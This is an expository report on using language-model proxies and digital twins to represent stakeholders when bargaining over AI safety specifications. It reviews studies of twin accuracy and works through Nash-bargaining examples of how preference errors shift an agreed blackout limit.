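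People can also endorse an inaccurate proxy. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents to answer household energy questions for them. Each participant corrected a written description of themselves, then tried the agent on three scenarios and helped to refine it where it went wrong. In a final survey, ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. The survey also asked participants about new scenarios. Fell gave the same scenarios to the agents, and their answers often differed from the participants' answers. Participants had not seen this comparison when they rated their agents.

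One scenario involved a proposal to slow electric car charging when little renewable power was available. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal and the person opposed it. With 12 participants this is only a pattern, but it would be a bad one in a bargain with a grid operator, because errors that all favour the operator don't cancel out, however many households send proxies. Another participant opposed a proposal because it had no fail-safe for a family with a sick child. That person's agent raised much the same concern, but supported the proposal and asked for safeguards.

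Fell also warns against treating the survey answers as the truth, since people have few settled views on unfamiliar questions. Some participants preferred their agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. A hospital reading its first safety specification could easily change its mind in the same way.

A user's failure to correct a proxy is weaker evidence that it is faithful than the user's explicit approval. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) reports that only 8 of 91 users of its deliberation platform had ever revised an opinion that an agent submitted for them. The others may have been satisfied with those opinions or may never have looked at them.

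In the budget experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately. They were still less satisfied than when they spoke for themselves, and their ratings of the agent's accuracy explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction. One participant felt that the agent had been "steamrolled", which is a complaint about the outcome more than about what the agent said.

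### Same actions, same transitions, same payoffs

For a safety specification, it seems natural to judge a proxy first by the result of the bargaining, because the hospital will have to work under the agreed limit long after people have forgotten the transcript. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar et al., 2025) makes this standard precise.

In their account, a decision takes T steps. Each step has a state, which can include everything said so far, and each participant takes an action, such as making an offer or writing a comment. A participant's behaviour is the probability of each action in each state. The decision mechanism, τ, produces the next state from the current state and everyone's actions, possibly with randomness. The final state is the outcome, ω, and a payoff function turns it into a number for each participant. Together,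 τ and the list of everyone's behaviours, π, determine how likely each outcome is.

Let π* be the list when all the people act for themselves, and π′ the list after proxies have replaced one or more of them. Jarrett and colleagues define three ways in which the two can be equivalent:

- **Same actions:** in every state, π′ gives each action the same probability as π*. A proxy that achieves this is a digital clone.
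- **Same transitions:** for any mechanism in a chosen class, and any way in a chosen class of assigning values to the situation one step ahead, the expected value is the same under π′ as under π*.
- **Same expected payoffs:** for any mechanism in the class, π′ and π* lead to the same expected payoffs at the end, even if they get there by different routes.

The averaging over one step is called a Bellman operator in reinforcement learning, and applying it T times gives the expected payoff of the whole process. If every step has the same average effect, so does the whole sequence, provided the class of values contains the result of each average. The definitions are therefore nested. Clones always have the same transitions, and lists with the same transitions always have the same expected payoffs.

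A proxy can meet the transition condition without being a clone. Suppose the hospital's negotiator opens every message with a remark about the weather, and nothing that follows depends on it. A proxy that always mentions rain will obtain the same payoffs. But if the classes include every conceivable mechanism and every way of assigning values, the transition condition becomes as strict as the clone condition, because some mechanism or assignment will depend on the remark.

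This is why Jarrett and colleagues consider copying too strong a test. It marks a proxy down for differences that don't affect the decision.

They also consider it too weak. An exact clone passes every test, but learned proxies are never exact, and small errors can compound. If a proxy matches the negotiator's reply 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of getting through 20 rounds without a mismatch. An early mistake can also lead the talks into situations in which the developer never observed the negotiator, where the 95% may no longer apply.

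Their measure of fidelity, which they call representativity, compares expected payoffs instead:

Representativity(π*, π′) = max over τ and Q of L(E[Q(ω)] under π* and τ, E[Q(ω)] under π′ and τ)

Here Q is a payoff function, E is the expected value, and L measures the discrepancy between the two sets of expected payoffs. Despite the name, a lower score is better, and zero means the proxies are equivalent to the people. The score is a maximum, so it comes from the mechanism in which the proxy does worst. Q covers all the participants, so a proxy that preserved the hospital's payoff but changed the operator's would still score above zero.

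### An experiment with substituted critiques

Jarrett and colleagues tested this on data from 1,662 consensus-finding episodes with 2,290 participants in the UK. In each episode, three to five people wrote their opinions on a political question, such as whether to tax large fortunes. A language model acting as mediator drafted a group statement, each person critiqued it, and the mediator revised it. The participants didn't see each other's opinions or critiques.

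The digital representatives replaced people only at the critique step. They were language models with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned them on critiques from 1,332 of the episodes and tested them on the other 330, with no participant in both sets. Each model received the person's opinion on the question under debate, along with their opinions and critiques on other questions. The task was fairly easy because the model had to apply a view the person had already stated. In a comparison of 1-billion-parameter models, those that received demographic facts instead of the opinions and critiques on other questions did much worse.

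One participant supported a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller fine-tuned model's critique only agreed with the draft and praised its nuance. The larger model's critique agreed and also repeated the participant's fear about a severe tax.

The researchers then gave the mediator the substituted critiques and compared the resulting group statements with those based on the real critiques. Predicted payoffs fell significantly when representatives without fine-tuning replaced either one participant or the whole group. With fine-tuned representatives, predicted payoffs fell little or not at all.

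The results were less clear on a second measure, the judgement of an automated rater. When a representative replaced one person, the models scored similarly, and even the smallest model without fine-tuning was only 13% below the ceiling. When representatives replaced everyone, the smallest model's gap grew to 30%, and the larger fine-tuned model did notably better than the rest. Jarrett and colleagues think the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques, which would explain why one poor representative lowered the score so little.

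That explanation exposes a weakness in the result standard. If a mechanism ignores what the hospital says, any proxy will obtain the same result as the hospital, even one that produces nonsense. A good score is evidence about the proxy only if the principal's participation could have changed the outcome, as it could in a Nash bargain between two parties.

The participants did not judge any of this. The payoffs came from a language model trained to predict how far each person would agree with a statement, and the automated rater was another language model, PaLM 2. Jarrett and colleagues say that human endorsement is the firmest ground for calling something a representative, and they intend their models for simulation, not to replace human accountability. The experiment also falls well short of their definition, which takes the worst case over a class of mechanisms, because it used one mediator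 and averaged over episodes. They trained the models to copy critiques and only afterwards tested them on outcomes. Although the scores would not carry over to specification bargaining, the method of swapping in a proxy and rerunning the decision would.

### How a wrong curve moves the blackout limit

In the blackout bargain, we can calculate the exact effect of a proxy's error. If a hospital's true utility is x, the Nash solution is a limit of 1%.

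If the hospital's proxy uses x^0.5 instead, the solver maximises x^0.5 × (1 − x), whose slope is zero when 0.5(1 − x) = x, so x = 1/3. The permitted blackout probability is then 10^-(1 + 2/3), or about 2.15%. The hospital's true utility falls from 0.50 to 0.33, and the operator's rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

This proxy would answer perfectly on any test made up of choices between fixed limits, but it would still lose a third of what the hospital should have gained.

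In general, a proxy that uses x^a leads to x = a/(1 + a). Small errors in a have a limited effect. If a is 0.9 instead of 1, the limit moves from 1% to about 1.13%.

If a proxy reports 10x instead of x, the Nash solution stays the same because it doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities. The report can change the result of a utilitarian mechanism, which picks the limit with the largest sum of utilities. With the true utilities, the sum is x + (1 − x) = 1, so every limit ties. With the inflated report, it is 10x + (1 − x) = 1 + 9x, which is largest at x = 1, a limit of 0.1%. Reporting 1.01x would have the same effect.

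The table adds two mechanisms. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Dong and colleagues' rule for collective consent uses only rankings and approvals, and the table shows the case where both sides reject every option.

| Mechanism | True utility, x | Proxy uses x^0.5 | Proxy uses 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 1% | 2.15% | 1% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 1% | 1.7% | 1% |
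| Largest sum of utilities | every limit ties | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Dong and colleagues' rule | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A proxy's fidelity therefore depends on the bargaining rule it is used with. The x^0.5 proxy is harmless under a rule that uses only rankings, and the 10x proxy is harmless unless the rule adds up utilities. If the parties changed the rule after testing their proxies, they would have to test them again.

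The 10x proxy also shows that the result standard differs from endorsement. Under the utilitarian sum, it gets the hospital the strictest limit on the scale. The hospital's board might be delighted, but the proxy has misreported the hospital's preferences at the operator's expense.

### Caution about limits, caution about blackouts

Errors of this kind do occur. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, answer lottery questions in the role of survey respondents from four cities. They gave the models only each respondent's age, gender, education, income and city. They then fitted a utility function proportional to x^(1−r), where 1 − r corresponds to a and a higher r means more caution about gambles. The models overstated people's caution in seven of the eight comparisons.

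In Sydney, for example, r was 0.42 for the real respondents and 0.64 for o1-mini's imitation of them. If the hospital's curve were wrong by the same amount, the Nash solution would move from about 1.8% to 3.0%. GPT-4o's answers for Sydney gave an r of 1.39. A curve with that r falls without limit as x approaches 0, so a solver could not calculate the hospital's gain from a deal if failing to reach one were as bad as x = 0. These r values come from money lotteries, and a proxy built from the hospital's own record should do better than one built from four demographic facts, but the values give some idea of how large the error can be.

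Overstated caution doesn't always hurt the principal, though. Roth and Rothblum showed in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (1982) that risk aversion, usually a disadvantage in bargaining, can become an advantage when an agreement may leave a party worse off than no deal. Agreeing to a blackout limit carries this risk, because the hospital might accept the controller and then suffer a blackout.

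For the hospital that cares only about the expected number of blackouts, the Nash solution limits the annual blackout risk to about 2.4%. The hospital assigns a utility of 1 to a year with the controller and no blackout, 0 to no deal, and −9 to a year with a blackout. If the blackout risk is p, its expected utility is 1 − 10p, so it would rather have no controller than a risk above 10%. If the proxy overstated the hospital's aversion to blackouts and assigned a year with one a utility of −19, expected utility would be 1 − 20p, the hospital would appear to prefer no deal above 5%, and the limit would tighten to about 1.4%.

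So the hospital gets a laxer limit if its proxy exaggerates its caution about gambles between limits, but a stricter limit if the proxy exaggerates its caution about the blackout itself. A tester who found only that the proxy was "too risk-averse" could not tell whether the error would make the agreed limit laxer or stricter.

A proxy that matches the hospital's choices between small cash lotteries might still have the wrong utility curve for blackouts. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) asked 254 people to describe risky dilemmas from their own lives and to choose between bolder and more cautious advice. Their answers to a survey about everyday risks predicted which advice they preferred, but their choices between lotteries worth up to $10 did not. The survey can't replace the lotteries, because it doesn't produce the utility numbers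 that a Nash solver needs. It is probably better to ask about gambles between actual blackout limits, and then compare the answers with decisions the hospital has made, such as how much it paid for its generators.

### What would the hospital have done itself?

The result standard compares the proxy's result with the one the hospital would get by participating itself, but that result can depend on how the hospital participates. According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on delegation to AI, people bargain more fairly through an agent they have programmed than when they bargain directly. A hospital might therefore ask for less in its instructions to a proxy than its negotiator would demand in person. A proxy that followed those instructions exactly would then get a different result from the negotiator, and it isn't obvious whether it should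 match the instructions or the negotiator.

The negotiator might also have lied. *Lying in negotiations*, a blog post, argues that every bargaining solution based only on the parties' utilities and the disagreement outcome is vulnerable to lying. A party that knows the other side's utility function can report whichever utility function of its own would get it the best outcome. If the hospital knew that the operator's utility was 1 − x, it could report x^9 and get x = 0.9, a limit of about 0.16%, while an honest proxy would get 1%. By the result standard, a proxy for a hospital that would lie has to lie too.

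Bargaining can still produce a reasonable agreement when both sides lie about their preferences. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studies two parties who divide up goods and can each choose which utility function to report. For several bargaining solutions, including Nash's, the equilibrium outcomes include the divisions that a market would produce if both parties had equal incomes and traded on their true preferences. This is somewhat reassuring when both sides can lie equally well, but not when one side sends a strategic negotiator and the other sends an honest preference model.

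For a safety specification, it seems better to compare the proxy's result with what the hospital would have obtained by reporting its preferences honestly. The operator could accept that benchmark too, and nobody has to guess how well the hospital bluffs.

### What a test would have to measure

The most direct test would run the same bargain twice, once with the hospital's own people and once with its proxy, with the same world model, other parties and disagreement outcome. It would need repeating, because both people and language models vary between runs. The study by Anthis and colleagues could not make this comparison, because participants worked on a different safety topic whenever they switched from speaking for themselves to sending an agent.

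A proxy should be scored by the loss in its principal's utility, because the share of matching answers can mislead. If the resident who chose the stricter of two drafts in 73 of 100 comparisons answered a similar set again, a proxy that always chose the stricter draft would match about 73% of the answers. A proxy that chose the stricter draft at random 73% of the time would match only about 61% (0.73² + 0.27²). But a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the first proxy's answers would give strictness an infinite weight, while one fitted to the second proxy's answers would give it roughly the right weight.

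A test also has to check whether the proxy refuses deals that are worse for its stakeholder than no deal. Suppose the hospital trusts the grid's human dispatchers and values no deal at 0.6. The Nash solution is then x = 0.8, a limit of about 0.25%. A proxy that valued no deal at 0 would accept x = 0.5, which is worse for the hospital than no deal.

Rare, high-stakes clauses are the hardest to test. If a specification has 100 clauses and the one about ventilators matters as much to the hospital as the other 99 together, a proxy that gets only the ventilator clause wrong is 99% accurate but loses half the value. Getting ten of the other clauses wrong instead would lower its accuracy to 90% but lose only about 5% of the value, if those clauses all matter equally. Averaging over many bargains also hides the problem. In a test with 330 episodes, like that of Jarrett and colleagues, a single disaster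 would be only 0.3% of the episodes averaged.

A tester can ask more questions about the highest-stakes issues, but establishing a low error rate takes many questions. If the proxy answers 100 independent questions about ventilators without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 correct answers in a row. Someone at the hospital would have to supply the right answer to each question, so the hospital could probably write the ventilator clause itself more quickly.

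## How well do current models represent individual people?

Researchers have tested digital twins on thousands of volunteers. They give a language model one person's interview or survey answers, ask it further questions, and compare its answers with the person's own.

The twins predict fairly well what people in general will answer. They are much worse at predicting how one person differs from everyone else, and a proxy in a bargain is there to represent those differences.

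### Two encouraging results

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 Americans who roughly mirrored the US population. An AI interviewer talked to each person for two hours about their life and their views on current issues. Each twin was a language model prompted with the person's whole transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words.

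The twins then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and behaviour. They chose the same option as the people they represented 68.85% of the time. Those people repeated only 81.25% of their own answers two weeks later. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, the source of the widely quoted "85%". Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71 on the same measure.

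*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI personality clones, calls this the strongest evidence that a model can match a specific person, but notes that it covers only questionnaires and set tasks, not live interaction or change over time. The results were also weaker on five economic games played for real money, in which people decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. In those games, the interview twins' average error was no smaller than that of the twins given only demographic facts. Bargaining over a blackout limit is probably more like those games than like a survey.

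*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui et al., 2025) is a public dataset for building twins. Over about a month, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions on topics including their personality, reasoning, finances and attitude to risk. The researchers held back 88 of the questions, mostly from classic experiments on biases in judgement, and used the rest to build the twins. They scored accuracy as one minus the gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. For example, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83.

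People who repeated the held-back questions scored 81.7% against their own earlier answers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twins, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, scored 71.7%. This is about 88% of the human figure, so the two projects seemed to agree.

### New questions for the same people

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies with a total of 1,784 returning Twin-2K-500 participants. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether participants would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Each participant's digital twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with that person's earlier answers. For comparison, the paper also tests the model with less information about each person.

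| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving a model 500 of a person's answers, rather than no information about that person, raised its accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. The answers from these digital twins were also closer to those of the model given no personal information than to those of the people they represented.

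The correlation column shows whether people who gave higher answers to a question also had twins that gave higher answers. It would be 1 if the twins' answers put everyone in the right order with the right spacing, and 0 if they were unrelated to the people's answers. The model given no information about the participants scored above 0 because some participants saw different versions of a question. A correlation of 0.197 is low. If the answers follow a bell curve, the twins' answers would put two random people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

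Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculated these across questions for each person. Almost everyone cares more about power for hospitals than about power for advertising screens. A twin that reflects this will rank the questions in roughly the right order for any owner, so its correlation will be high even if it doesn't capture how owners differ.

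Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, rebuilt the Twin-2K-500 twins with six other models, from the DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss families. The twins' accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. Correlations across questions were medium to large, but correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and no better than chance on about half the tasks.

### How a twin can score well without knowing anyone

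Suppose 85% of people answer yes to every question in a test. A twin that always answers yes will score 85% on average without using any information about the person it represents. If people repeat their own answers 90% of the time, dividing by that rate raises the twin's score to 94%.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, propose a measure called de-meaned R², on which such a twin can't score well. For each question, they subtract the average human answer from both the person's answer and the twin's. De-meaned R² is the squared correlation between these two sets of differences across all people and questions. A score of 0 means that the twins' differences from the average have no linear relation to those of the people they represent.

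For example, suppose four residents rate the importance of preventing blackouts at 60, 70, 80 and 90 out of 100, an average of 75. Their twins answer 74, 76, 75 and 75. The twins are wrong by 10 points on average, so their accuracy is 90%, the same as if they had all answered 75. The residents' differences from the average are −15, −5, 5 and 15, and the twins' are −1, 1, 0 and 0. The correlation between them is about 0.32, which gives a de-meaned R² of 10%.

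Ahn and colleagues applied the measure to predictions from four earlier projects. They also calculated how accurately the average of other people's answers to each question would have predicted an individual's answer.

| Data | Model | Twins' accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' 2025 studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
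| US election survey, 2016 | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science studies | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The average answer was more accurate than the twins every time. The comparison is a little unfair to the twins, because calculating the average requires other people's answers to the same question, which the twins didn't have. Nobody would have those answers at first for a new clause in a safety specification. But the comparison shows that an accuracy of 70% or 75% is no evidence that a twin represents its owner as an individual.

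Using the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500, Ahn and colleagues found that 61.2% of the variance in people's departures from the average was stable from one occasion to the next. A perfect twin could therefore have reached a de-meaned R² of 61.2%. The actual twins scored 5.3%, so random variation in people's answers, which no model could predict, explains only part of their low score.

Most of the stable variance was specific to the question, as when someone with ordinary views on most subjects cares a great deal about power cuts at night. Only a small part came from people who tend to give high or low answers to everything. The twins recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

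Digital twins can reproduce an experiment's average effect while predicting almost nothing about the individuals in it. Wang and colleagues reanalysed 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500. In one, describing the same choice in terms of gains or losses shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and their twins' answers by a similar 0.94. But among people who saw the same description, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028.

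One of the 12 experiments, the Allais problem, asks people to choose between lotteries. All the twins gave the same answer, although the people they represented gave different ones. This was only one question, put to a fairly small model, but a developer who fitted utility functions to such answers would have given every stakeholder the same function.

### Choices between policies

Survey questions and psychology experiments don't closely resemble what a proxy would do. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), the first chapter of *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studied choices between policies. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 people made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants and had them predict the choices of the other half.

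LLaMA-2 7B was right 76.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B about 70%. In most cases, the models did better than the rule that people always prefer proposals from the candidate on their side of politics. They also predicted choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which that rule can't predict, with 65% to 77% accuracy.

All of these models are now long out of date. They also weren't twins in the sense used here, because the only information they had about people in the test half was a demographic profile. Two people with the same profile would have received the same predictions, and some of the accuracy presumably came from proposals that nearly everyone liked. The method was better suited to estimating what the whole group wanted. Using the choices of only 5% of the participants, the researchers could explain about 30% of the variation in the proposals'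 popularity, and adding a model's predictions for others raised this to about 75%.

The closest later result comes from Ahn and colleagues, who separately analyzed ten questions in Twin-2K-500 about support for particular policies. The GPT-4.1-mini twins recovered about a quarter of the stable, question-specific differences between people on these questions, compared with less than 1% on 29 others. The twins' records included party and ideology, which probably helped. But Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others, so the advantage may be limited to policies that divide people along party lines. How a hospital's staff vote is unlikely to predict the hospital's view of a 1% blackout limit.

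### What these errors would do to a bargain

Digital twins differ from each other less than people do. Peng and colleagues found this for 154 of their 164 outcomes. Using the same data, Ahn and colleagues found that the typical spread of the twins' answers was 63% of the human spread.

We can combine that figure with the de-meaned R² to estimate how far a twin's answer moves from the average when its owner's does. An R² of 4.4% corresponds to a correlation of 0.21, and multiplying that by 0.63 gives about 0.13. So if someone's answer is 30 points above the average, their twin's would typically be about 4 points above it. This estimate is rough because it mixes a median with a pooled figure, but the twins' answers clearly stay close to the average.

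Now suppose a hospital has unusually old generators. The difference between a 1% and a 0.1% blackout limit matters far more to it than the difference between 10% and 1%, and its utility is x³. The average hospital's utility is x, and the operator's is 1 − x. If the old-generator hospital's proxy used its true utility function, the Nash solution would be x = 0.75, a limit of about 0.3%. If the proxy reflected only 13% of the difference between this hospital and the average one, the exponent would be 1.26 instead of 3. The solution would then be x = 0.56, a limit of about 0.8%, and the hospital's true utility would fall from 0.42 to 0.17. The average hospital would lose nothing by using the same kind of proxy.

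A proxy pulled towards the average doesn't always hurt an unusual hospital. A hospital with brand-new generators might have an exponent below 1, and such a proxy would get it a stricter limit than an accurate one would, at the operator's expense. But the hospital that loses from this pull is the one that most needs protection.

With many stakeholders, proxies that vary less than the people they represent miss objections. Suppose each of 1,000 households would refuse any limit laxer than some minimum strictness, and these minimums follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15. If the operator offers x = 0.6, about 250 households will refuse. Proxies with the same average but 63% of the spread would produce only about 145 refusals. At x = 0.8, 23 households would refuse, but the proxies would produce less than one refusal. Those 23 households may be the ones with a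 ventilator at home. Under Dong and colleagues' rule for collective consent, a group's power to block an option depends on its size, so a minority that the proxies fail to represent can't block an option.

Understating differences between stakeholders can also cause a solver to miss deals that would suit everyone. Suppose the grid has one backup battery, which can serve either a dialysis clinic or a care home at a time. The clinic assigns 80 of its 100 points to daytime use and 20 to nighttime use, and the care home does the opposite. Giving the clinic the days and the care home the nights is worth 80 points to each. But if both proxies report the average of 50 and 50, a solver can't distinguish this arrangement from the reverse, which is worth only 20 points to each.

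In this example, even a small difference in the right direction would be enough for the solver to find the better deal, so the low correlations are more worrying than the narrow spread. A developer can widen the spread fairly easily, but that doesn't correct wrong predictions. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. According to Ahn and colleagues, the fine-tuned model also recovered less than half as much of the question-specific signal as it had before fine-tuning, and its average answers moved further from the human averages. In the example with 1,000 households, such proxies might produce a more realistic number of refusals, but often on behalf of the wrong households.

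### Who the twins get wrong

Models represent some people less accurately than others. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral people's social media posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. The models were most accurate for people who scored near the middle of a trait. For people with very high or very low scores, the models often gave scores close to the middle, or did well at one end of the scale and badly at the other. An average over all users would hide this, because most people are near the middle.

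Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. In the Brazilian study, all six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and graduates better than people without a degree. Interviews may reduce these disparities, since Park and colleagues found smaller accuracy gaps between racial and ideological groups with twins built from interviews than with twins built from demographic data. On Habermolt, the opinions that agents produced on their own tended to resemble one another, so differences between people can also shrink when agents write freely.

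Some errors run in the same direction for nearly everyone. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they represented, and found targeted advertising less intrusive. If twins are also more accepting of AI controllers, proxies for the public would lean towards the operator before the bargaining began. Fell's household energy agents erred in a similar direction, supporting a charging proposal that the people they represented opposed.

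Twins can also be too rational. In one experiment that Zhang and Ma repeated, people decide whether to accept a vaccine. About 45% typically refuse, which psychologists attribute to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than harm from doing nothing. Among the twins for which Zhang and Ma give figures, between 0.2% and 9.4% refused. This matters for a safety specification because many people may object more to a blackout that an AI controller causes than to one it fails to prevent. Although an economist might call that a mistake, a proxy that corrects it without asking its principal no longer represents that person's views.

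### Would richer data help?

The most hopeful result comes from *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), which built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984. Each twin used up to 766 of a person's answers to predict 183 others. Google's Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 78.8%, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 had the highest correlation across people, 0.59. By the same calculation as before, a model with that correlation would correctly pick the higher of two people about 70% of the time. Both models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

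Giving the twins the full record instead of basic demographic facts raised the correlation by 0.22 on average, although the last quarter of the answers added almost nothing. Twins were also usually more accurate when they received the original questions and answers rather than a written summary. A summary could lose the kind of detail a solver would need. One woman had answered "does not apply at all", the lowest of several levels, to a question about getting annoyed when others take her attention away, but the summary said only that she does not react annoyed.

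The questions were probably easier than most, however. Only seven of the 183 (3.8%) were about attitudes, values or personality, and most were about migration, housing, work, income and the like. The twins reached correlations of 0.25 to 0.36 from demographic facts alone, higher than Peng and colleagues' twins reached with 500 answers. Facts about someone's circumstances tend to be correlated, so a model that knows a person's job and household can often guess their income. The German result is therefore encouraging evidence that a proxy could estimate a hospital's weekly diesel use, but it is less clear that the hospital's records would reveal how much risk it is willing to accept.

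In other studies, extra data has brought smaller gains. A later version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* compared twins built from interviews, from surveys and from both. Relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers, the interview twins scored 83%, the survey twins 82% and the combined twins 86%, against 74% for twins built from demographics alone. In the original version, deleting 80% of each interview lowered the score only from 85% to 79%. Di Cursi and colleagues found that giving a model more of someone's posts did not reliably reduce its errors.

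The relevance of the information a model gets about a person seems to matter more than the amount. When Zhang and Ma gave digital twins only the answers most relevant to a personality test, the twins did nearly as well as when they had all the answers. GPT-4 was fairly good at filling in a personality questionnaire consistently when Di Cursi and colleagues just told it the person's trait scores. For a hospital's proxy, ten answers about blackouts may help more than a two-hour interview about the hospital's history.

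### Would better training or stronger models help?

Training a model on human behaviour has helped mainly with the behaviour it was trained on. The fine-tuned Qwen model in the table above was trained on 170 social science studies. A version from an earlier stage of its training had a de-meaned R² of 7.6% on those studies but only 0.7% on 40 new ones. The final version scored 1.8% on the new studies, the same as GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training. Peng and colleagues found that Centaur, a model trained to predict choices in psychology experiments, did worse than GPT-4.1.

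Better predictions are possible, though. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, an ordinary statistical model, to the same records the twins had used. For each question, it learned from other participants' answers how to predict a person's answer from their records. It scored 15.4% on Twin-2K-500, about three times the twins' score. So the records contained information that the twins did not use, or could not use without seeing how other people had answered.

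This suggests an approach for a specification that affects many similar stakeholders. If 10,000 households have a say in a blackout limit, a developer could ask a few hundred of them about the limit itself and use their answers to predict the rest. This approach wouldn't work with only one hospital and one grid operator, because there are no similar stakeholders to learn from.

Newer models have made little difference. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best overall results from GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers turned off, which raised the correlation to 0.23. On de-meaned R², GPT-4.1 scored 4.4%, while the newer models all scored below 3.5%. One possible reason, cited by Kinzinger and Hartmann, is that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant makes its behaviour less like a person's.

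Wang and colleagues had digital twins built on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B, predict what Democrats and Republicans think of each other. The test should have favoured the twins, because knowing someone's party ought to help with these predictions. Newer models and fuller profiles improved some scores but didn't reliably reduce the number of real people a researcher would have to ask.

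None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026. Ahn and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to help write their paper and its code, but not as twins. These models may well do better, particularly at inferring from a person's record how they would answer an unfamiliar question. But a better model can't recover a preference that nothing in the record reveals, and Ahn and colleagues could not tell how much of the shortfall came from missing information and how much from the models.

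None of the studies asked people or their twins to choose a formal limit on the probability of harm. Twin-2K-500 does include questions about risk, such as rating the risks and benefits of bicycles and other things, or whether to accept a vaccine. But its questions that measure caution about gambles are about money, and Fish and colleagues' results suggest that such answers may not carry over to other kinds of risk.

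The surest way to improve a hospital's proxy is therefore to ask the hospital about blackout limits before the bargaining starts. If the operator then proposes a clause nobody had foreseen, such as a laxer limit during heatwaves, the proxy has to predict the hospital's answer.

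## What happens when AI proxies negotiate with each other?

Suppose a developer has solved the prediction problem, so the hospital's proxy has exactly the right utility function, x. If a solver does the bargaining, it takes both parties' utility functions and returns the Nash solution, a blackout limit of 1%. If the proxy has to exchange offers with the operator's proxy, it could end up with a limit of 1.6% or worse, because an accurate utility function doesn't guarantee a good outcome in negotiation.

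Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations between language models over things like the price of a used car. Some agents had their user's preferences in full from the start and negotiated alone. Others had to ask the user, played by another language model, for those preferences and needed the user's approval for the deal. The agents that had to ask earned 13.7% more on average. They made 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9, and in most of the games they conceded less at a time. About half the gain remained when the user gave real answers only at the start.

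The extra involvement made no significant difference in two games where the parties divided several kinds of items, which each party valued differently. Negotiating a specification with many clauses may be more like those games than like haggling over a car.

### How a proxy gives ground

The hospital has authorised its proxy to accept any limit from x = 0.4 upwards. If the proxy mentions this, the operator's proxy can offer exactly 0.4, a limit of 1.6%, and wait.

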